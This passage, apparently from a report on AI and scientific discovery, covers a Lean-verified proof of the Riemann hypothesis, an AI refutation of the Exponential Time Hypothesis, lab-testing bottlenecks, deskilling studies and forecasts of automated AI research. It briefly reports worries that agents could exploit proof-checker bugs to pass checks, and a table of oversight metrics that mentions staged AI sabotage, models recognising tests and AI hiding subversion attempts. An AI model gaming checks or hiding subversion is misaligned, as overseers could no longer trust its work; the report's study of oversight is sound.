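The results in security and mathematics are evidence against the claim that AI slows discovery in general, though Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged that some fields might be exceptions. A working attack or a formal proof can show that a result in these fields is correct, so reviewers depend less on an author's reputation or writing. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more plausible in fields where checking a result requires years of trials or expert judgement. They also raise a concern about lost understanding, which a correct proof does not address.

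Easy checking cannot be the whole explanation, however, because algorithms are also easy to test. METR calls the lack of acceleration in algorithms a puzzle. AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, or AI may be worse at this kind of problem. People may also have spent less on AI for algorithms than on AI for finding vulnerabilities.

### What may change when AI works alone

Several of these findings depend on choices people make. Language models help authors write in English, and scientists choose projects that suit their careers and funders. An autonomous system would need neither a permanent job nor help with English, so the gains in papers per author and the results on NIH grants are weak evidence of how much it would discover. The preprint data also end in June 2024, long before the current generation of research agents.

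Research could stay concentrated on data-rich topics if AI systems only analyse existing data, but this concentration might weaken if they could run their own laboratory experiments. More capable AI might also broaden research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises economic models by Gans in which limited AI makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists do more incremental work, while sufficiently capable AI leads them to explore. In these models, scientists still choose the topics.

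Findings about the models' behaviour are more likely to apply to autonomous research. An autonomous system that proposes few null hypotheses and rates its own ideas generously would have no scientist to correct either tendency. But Bao and colleagues tested general-purpose models that had one attempt and ran no experiments. A research agent would get negative results whether or not it had predicted them, and Agora's agents recorded their failures. Those agents also concentrated on one idea without any career incentive, which suggests that removing human incentives would not be enough to keep research broad.

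The limit on human attention would become more serious with autonomous agents, which can add papers without adding human readers. Scientists who use AI to write more papers are at least potential readers of one another's work.

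## Whether people can still check and understand the results

Agents that publish more papers give people more to read, but in mathematics a computer can now check a proof that nobody has read. This saves reviewers a great deal of work, but they don't learn from the check why the result is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof. When he started to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow "had nothing". He really understood the result only years later, when he co-wrote a different proof of it.

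### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all of the function's zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some "trivial" ones that mathematicians already understood. This would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true.

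Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude from early October to mid-November 2026. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement for curves over finite fields. That method uses polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as (x − 2)³ does at x = 2, but multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a real problem that resembled that setting. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a very long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude also did much of the technical work, and Alpöge says he has not yet mastered large parts of the result.

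On 20 November, he released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The code contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments, and it had no accompanying paper. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Reading that many would take about eight years at 30 pages every working day.

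The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo who had checked the first version, checked this one within a day (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sernau's team also made a "readable" edition, about four times as long as the compact one.

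Mathematicians understand the proof's outline much better than its core. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x cannot rise much above √x across long ranges of x. The first well-understood step uses this limit to rule out zeros of the zeta function with a real part above ½, the value the hypothesis requires. A zero with a real part of 0.6, for example, would sometimes make the sum reach about x^0.6, which is ten billion times √x when x = 10^100. The second step rules out zeros with a real part below ½, because each would have a mirror image with a real part above ½.

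The hard estimate is the part people cannot yet explain. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. Its 22 November draft reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The complete proof has passed Lean's checks, so these gaps are in the human explanation. Maier wrote at the time that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from start to finish.

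Two weeks is a short time to absorb a proof of this size, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is less hopeful and thinks extracting the ideas will take years, according to a summary in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### What a proof checker guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

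Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The table shows how the Lean community answered them for the Riemann hypothesis.

| Question | What could go wrong | How people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | The code proves something else | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
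| Does the code compile? | The proof is incomplete or broken | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | The code quietly redefines a term | Two tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | The proof exploits a bug in the checker | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Software can answer the last three questions, but the first requires someone who knows the mathematics. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. But if a misstatement happened to be true, Lean could accept a valid proof of it even though it was not the intended theorem.

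An expert can read two lines of code, but some theorem statements depend on thousands. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the "sporadic" groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI managed to prove it. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because people had written and checked its statement before any AI proved it.

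Sometimes the Lean code and the accompanying paper don't prove the same thing. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

A paper and its Lean code can also reach the same conclusion by different arguments. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The theorem is still true if the Lean proof is valid. But Lean does not check the argument in the paper, so a mathematician could learn a faulty argument there and try to reuse it.

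Proof checkers needed more scrutiny once AI became good at finding bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof, although Breitner had seen no agent try this without instructions. In response, he wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This checker was one of those used on the Riemann hypothesis.

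### Why the Exponential Time Hypothesis was easier to absorb

A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, and people understood that result much faster. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic problem made up of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

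Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, whose main factor is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction that multiplies n, log log n / √log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually needs fewer steps than 2^(cn) for any fixed c > 0. But it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and hidden constants ignored, it is still 0.97 for a million variables and falls to 0.13 only when n has about 3,000 digits. The refutation therefore matters far more for theory than for solving real 3-SAT problems.

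Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. The paper's preprint site labels it "Human understanding: some parts". By 28 October, within days of OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Fortnow had not verified the original but considered it safe to assume the hypothesis was false, and he told readers to start with O'Donnell's paper.

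Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports on an even more accessible proof from late November, by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. The proof is 18 pages long, and they call it elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, but write that the main ideas were their own. By then, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had also outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

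The mathematics was part of the reason. Mazor and Pass could make their proof self-contained, whereas a number theorist whom Torres cites says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. O'Donnell and Kintali could also use a slower algorithm to simplify the proof, because any algorithm that beat 2^(cn) for every c was enough. The Riemann hypothesis leaves much less room for this kind of simplification, because a weaker version of the hard estimate would still allow zeros off the line.

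Presentation mattered too. Both companies published papers on 3-SAT that other researchers could start to simplify, while Alpöge released uncommented code. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, ranks three AI-assisted results that Alpöge worked on by how "digested" they are. The most digested, about the motion of an idealised fluid, has a proof written for people to read. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations, has a broadly clear strategy but still needs a properly written proof. The Riemann proof comes last. The order probably reflects both the difficulty of the mathematics and how much work people had put into the write-up.

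A proof that nobody understands can also make a good problem less useful for later research. Tao (2026) warned in September, before the Navier–Stokes result, that an AI solution might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids without such a theorem, so it would hardly change their work. On this view, much of the benefit of solving the problem comes from the methods people learn while working on it.

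### Fields without a proof checker

Outside mathematics and software, researchers usually have to test ideas against the real world. A chemist, for example, cannot confirm that a predicted compound exists by checking the reasoning behind the prediction. Testing can therefore hold up research even if AI makes ideas almost effortless to produce, as Tomašev and colleagues expect.

Suppose a laboratory can test 100 compounds a month, and 5% of the compounds that AI proposes work. The laboratory makes five discoveries a month whether the AI proposes a thousand compounds or a million, and the extra proposals only lengthen the queue. Better AI would double the discoveries if it raised the success rate to 10%, and it would also help if it made each test cheaper.

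Materials science already has a queue of AI predictions waiting to be tested. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures and judged 381,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) first reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. At that rate, one such laboratory would need more than 430 years to make all 381,000, and a hundred would need more than four years.

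Even that calculation is too optimistic, because someone also has to interpret the results. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the robotic laboratory's data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis of its X-ray measurements was unreliable and that many of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered versions of known ones. The robots sped up the experiments, but experts in crystal structure still had to find the errors.

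More laboratories would shorten the queue for crystals, but they cannot shorten every test. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, but they first have to show that it predicts survival.

### Whether people keep the skills to check

Experts could find those errors because they knew how to analyse the data themselves. People usually learn such skills by doing the work that AI is now taking over. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI help affects learning. They gave 52 software developers, most early in their careers, short tasks that required a programming library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant.

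All the developers then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check code written by AI. The developers who used the assistant had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores varied widely around the average, depending on how developers used the assistant. Developers who let it write or repair their code typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts or code scored 65% or more. These groups were small, and developers chose their own approach, so the more able or curious ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The quiz also came right after a single session, so it can't show the effects over a career.

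The best-known evidence that AI may erode existing skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the patients were similar, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more of every hundred people examined than they had before.

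Another result from the study makes the cause less certain. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. Loss of skill might explain this if it outweighed the help from AI, but so might a change in the patients or workload. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. A randomised trial in which some doctors went without AI for several months would be a better test.

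These two studies cover different risks. An experienced doctor who loses some skill may recover it with practice, but a developer who never learned to debug has no such skill to recover. If companies automate the routine work that trains junior researchers, they could run short of experienced reviewers several years later, even if their current senior staff keep their skills.

### Illusions of understanding

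People may also fail to notice that they have stopped understanding. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI might think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. They might also think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. And they might think the tools are neutral, even though the tools reflect their training data and the choices of the people who built them.

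Psychologists have good evidence for the first of these in ordinary life. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. People lowered their ratings after they had to explain step by step how the devices worked.

An experiment in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (Sloman and Rabb, 2016) is closer to the situation with AI. Participants read about made-up natural phenomena, such as a newly discovered glowing rock. They rated their own understanding higher when they were told that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though they had not seen the explanation. The effect largely disappeared when they were told that the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. An AI system that is always available to answer questions might have a similar effect, because people would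 feel they could get the explanation at any time.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* also provides some evidence from people using AI. Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems and let them use ChatGPT. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. The experiment measured how well people judged their answers, which is not quite the same as how well they understood the answers.

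Few of these participants were scientists working on their own subjects, so the evidence shows that people are prone to such illusions but not how common they are in research. Hao and colleagues' finding that AI-based papers concentrate on topics with plenty of data is some indirect evidence that scientists hold the second mistaken belief. But it shows only which topics scientists work on, and they may know what they are leaving out.

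Mathematicians do not seem to have overestimated how well they understood the Riemann proof. They said openly that they could not explain it, and Tao ranked it by how little people had digested it. It helped that the proof consisted of millions of lines of code, which nobody could mistake for an explanation. A fluent summary written by AI would be easier to mistake for one.

### AI as a teacher

AI can also help people understand more. Human proofs were often hard to follow long before AI wrote any. Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous ones, and that researchers sometimes have to trust the author and other readers. He sees an advantage in today's AI because it can help a reader past a difficult step. Before, he asked the authors for help only as a last resort.

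AI also lets people check results they could not have checked before. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians with a subscription to a leading model can now verify their own papers. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

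Education researchers have measured large benefits from well-designed AI tutors. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard University. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class with group exercises. Test scores rose more than twice as much with the tutor, and the typical student spent 49 minutes with it, compared with an hour in class.

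The design of an AI tutor strongly affects how much students learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students one of two versions of GPT-4, or neither, while they practised mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI than students who had practised without AI. Students using this chatbot often asked it for the answer. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores.

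Teachers had given both successful tutors correct solutions. Mathematicians who ask AI to explain the hard estimate in the Riemann proof have no textbook to compare the explanation with. They can also ask it to write each step in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that the formal step matches the sentence it is meant to support.

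## What AI researchers expect, from interviews and forecasts

Proofs, tests and company records show what AI has already done. Judging how soon it might take over the research that people still direct also requires considering what well-informed people expect. Their jobs and social circles can influence their judgement, so how a study chose them matters.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. The paper also describes two earlier interview studies. In 2024, Owen of Epoch AI asked eight researchers about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI might be able to do them. Another group asked five researchers what would hold up progress if AI did all the work. Field and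 colleagues also asked about risks and remedies.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The idea that it would make other AI risks worse came up in 18 interviews, and the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17. A researcher at a leading company described how people might lose their understanding of AI in stages. First, they would no longer know how a model works. Then the model would stop reasoning in a form they could read. Finally, it would do things it could not explain to them, just as nobody could fully explain today's language models to a ten-year-old.

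The 80% who were worried are a share of the 25 people interviewed, not of AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who take the subject seriously were probably more likely to be found in these ways and to accept. Field and colleagues did look for dissenters, and they don't claim to describe what the whole field believes.

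The researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. To explain the difference, one company researcher said that people at the companies had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Academics said that universities reward criticism and that companies have investors to impress. Some company researchers said that people who expect rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies, so the divide may partly reflect who chooses to work where.

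Fifteen interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas or judging them. They often expected generating and judging ideas to be harder to automate. The shadow evaluations of 2026 support this view, since the agents managed the engineering but chose their methods badly.

The interviews are less reliable for exact counts. According to the paper's main text, half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, but the abstract gives 17 of 25. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts.

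### Why both sides can claim the same evidence

The day-and-a-half workshop at Georgetown in July 2025 brought together invited researchers, policy experts and forecasters from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues describe four differing views of how automation might proceed, which often led participants to talk past each other.

| Picture | Pace of AI research | People's role |
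|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next | Shrinks towards nothing |
| Fizzle | Levels off early because improvements yield too little | Shrinks as AI does more of the work |
| Amdahl's law | Limited by the tasks AI cannot do | Stays large |
| Expanding pie | Possibly very fast | Stays central because new kinds of work keep appearing |

At the time, AI models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general ability, while an optimist could blame the software around the models and expect a quick fix. A rise in the share of tasks that AI can do is just as ambiguous. The optimist expects automating some tasks to speed up work on the rest. The sceptic replies that AI first takes over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so faster automation only means that researchers reach the next obstacle sooner.

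The same argument could apply to METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, because the index behind it is best at measuring well-specified tasks. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from coding to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and then to setting strategy. They warn that evidence about the last two might arrive only shortly before full automation.

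Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the AI companies. Some thought AI able to do AI research would soon be good at almost everything. Others thought it would need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, in each field. If the second group is right, governments would have some time to respond after AI research became automated.

### How likely a sudden acceleration seemed

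METR (2025) quantified both disagreements in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records on general forecasting questions, how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

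The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that such an achievement would resolve most of the disagreement, although almost all of the change came from the superforecasters. The specialists may already have expected AI to reach that level, or they may have thought that something else, such as computing power, would limit the speed-up.

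The two groups still disagreed widely about the effects. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The specialists' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. Specialists generally thought rapid acceleration implied AI with broad, human-level abilities, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back its effects.

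Only 18 people took part, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two of them could change a median considerably. METR calls the results suggestive.

### Superintelligence within a year, or no explosion

By late 2026, the range of published forecasts had become very wide. Cotra wrote in November that if the current acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Her argument starts from an estimate, which she calls very uncertain, that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster. Better AI should speed them up further, and they should then produce still better AI sooner.

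Cotra came third among more than 400 participants in a survey of forecasts for 2025, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. That is a reason to take her seriously, but predicting a year of test scores and company revenue is different from predicting a process that has never happened.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for early predictions about solar power and batteries, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He says that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to make up for ideas getting harder to find. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and admits that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

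Cotra and Naam both accept that AI speeds up research and that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about whether each improvement in AI produces enough extra research to bring the next improvement sooner. Cotra's extrapolation relies on this being true, while Naam calculates that the extra research falls far short of what is needed.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this step into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. METR's report persuaded Davidson that the first link was much stronger than he had thought, but changed his view of the second less. If AI labour has already doubled the pace, a shortage of computing power cannot be as severe a limit as some economists believed, though it could become that severe later.

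Davidson therefore expects full automation much sooner than before but thinks an explosion is only moderately more likely. In a version published six days later, Davidson added that the earlier forecast for full automation is based on taking METR's report at face value.

Part of Naam's case was that there were no signs of acceleration. He wrote before that report appeared, and that part is now much weaker. The rest could still hold, because research can run at twice its old speed without continuing to get faster. But his estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger depends heavily on how it is calculated. Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a gain of 9% a point against the 15% needed, so the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

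### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters later explained that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The best score on one coding test was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The project had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but put the real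 lead at no more than two months.

The 65% figure depends on how they combined the results. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, although almost half of the predictions were about computing power. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace on their published graph, but that graph contained an error. Growth was slightly ahead of schedule when compared with a central version of their original model.

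Their later forecasts moved in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected slower progress, reports that these forecasts moved towards its own during 2025 and then back in early 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly and said they felt somewhat more confident.

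Less than three months later, after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They infer from METR's figures that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times faster, which would be five months ahead of the original scenario. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4%. Either their model was badly wrong, which they think likely, or METR's estimate is too high.

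Cotra, Davidson and Lifland's team agree that automation is coming sooner, but they all relied heavily on the same METR report, so an error in METR's estimate would affect all three forecasts.

Other forecasts have been too high or too low. In the 2025 survey in which Cotra did well, participants expected a score of 88% on the coding test by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

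Experts seem to have been too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median member of a large expert panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. About a year later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. A 60% chance by 2040 implies only about a 6% chance in the first year, if the chance is the same every year. This one early success is a reason to suspect that the panel's other dates are too late, though it does not discredit the panel.

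There is little basis for trusting one kind of forecaster over another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Such track records can't show who is right about an intelligence explosion, because forecasters have had few chances to test their predictions on anything similar.

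### Company predictions and loose definitions

Company leaders have made some of the most precise predictions. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an automated research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. OpenAI announced the intern in September 2026, but the company itself had set the target, worked towards it and judged that it had been met.

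These leaders know about unpublished models and can direct money to making their predictions come true. They also benefit if investors and recruits believe them. However, some people outside the companies hold similar views. Clark and Pachocki co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper with academics including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It says that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, but that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. People join a position paper because they broadly agree with it, so its list of authors doesn't show how common the view is.

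Forecasters may also use the same words for different events. In METR (2026), two researchers write that conflicting definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused much confusion. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that automated AI research meant AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. They also cite a stricter definition, which requires AI that could replace any remote researcher at a leading company. Today's systems meet only the first definition, so two interviewees could have named the same risk while imagining very different systems. Although METR's pilot study defined its threefold acceleration in detail, some participants' written explanations suggested that they had understood it differently.

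## Using metascience to decide what people should do

Metascience can help a manager decide how researchers should spend next week. Published forecasts offer little help with this because they range from superintelligence within a year to no intelligence explosion. People can instead measure how much research AI does, how many errors get past review and which results matter most, and then spend their time where it does the most good. Most of these methods are new, and researchers have tested only a few.

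### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. It focuses on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company can have good monitoring tools and capable reviewers but still skip the review to save time, so the paper distinguishes the ability to oversee research from the oversight people carry out.

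Automation could widen or narrow the gap between the pace of science and people's understanding of it. Agents that write code give researchers more time to check it, and the agents leave detailed logs that would be impractical to demand of human colleagues. But agents also produce more output to check. Companies may employ fewer people who could check it, and those people may lose their detailed knowledge of the code.

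| Metric | What it could show about oversight | Who has the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tests | How soon people may hand over more work | Companies and outside testers | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether human supervision still improves results | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on the tasks and people chosen |
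| Staged sabotage by AI | How often monitoring catches it | Companies | AI told to cheat may behave unlike AI that cheats unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | How closely people need to watch a model | Companies and outside testers | Models may recognise the test |
| Gains in computing efficiency | How fast people must keep up | Companies, with outside estimates | Gains may come from better data or larger training runs |
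| Staff surveys | Whether AI helps with checking | Companies | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in major decisions | Where an AI error would matter most | Companies | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Researchers' use of time | How long people spend on review | Companies | Time spent is not the same as attention |
| Defects in AI's work | How many errors get past review | Companies | Nobody counts errors that nobody finds |
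| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Companies | AI may hide its attempts |
| Number of researchers | How many people could check the work | Companies, partly public | Hiring changes for many other reasons |
| Uses of computing power | How much work AI does inside the company | Companies, with rough outside estimates | Companies may sort the same activity differently |
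| Computing's share of research spending | Whether AI is replacing people | Companies | The price of chips may have changed |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Which actions nobody reviews | Companies | People may approve requests without reading them |

Several of these metrics are hard to interpret alone. Suppose an AI system makes 50 faulty code changes a month, and careful reviewers catch 40 of them. If the reviewers start to hurry and catch only 20, they record half as many defects, even though the AI is no better and three times as many faulty changes get through. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest recording how people reviewed each piece of work and when they discovered each defect. Companies could do this for a random sample of the work.

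They think companies could most easily start measuring oversight by tracking AI's part in major decisions, how researchers use their time, and the permission lists. Tracing defects back to the review that missed them would take the most effort. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and combine them across the industry. Outside researchers can already use public sources to estimate the number of researchers and what computing power is mainly used for.

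Most of the metrics describe automation that has already happened, so a worrying trend may appear too late. A small rise in the measured share of automated work can also mean a much faster pace of research. Under Amdahl's law, research can be at most 20 times faster while people still do 5% of the work, but that limit disappears when AI takes over the remaining 5%.

Companies might also understate how much they have automated, for fear that governments will intervene. Outside audits would help, and so would having another organisation run the staff surveys. Companies already publish test scores and misalignment results, and Anthropic has surveyed its staff about productivity. Tracking defects by level of review would be more informative about oversight but would require new systems.

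### What governments ask developers to do and report

The British government has so far relied on cooperation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute plans to work out good practice with developers and does not want to mandate requirements, though this work could later inform formal standards. The paper also warns that AI progress has outpaced several existing practices for managing risk, especially because risks now appear while a model is still in development. A company that tests its models only just before release would miss what they do inside the company until then.

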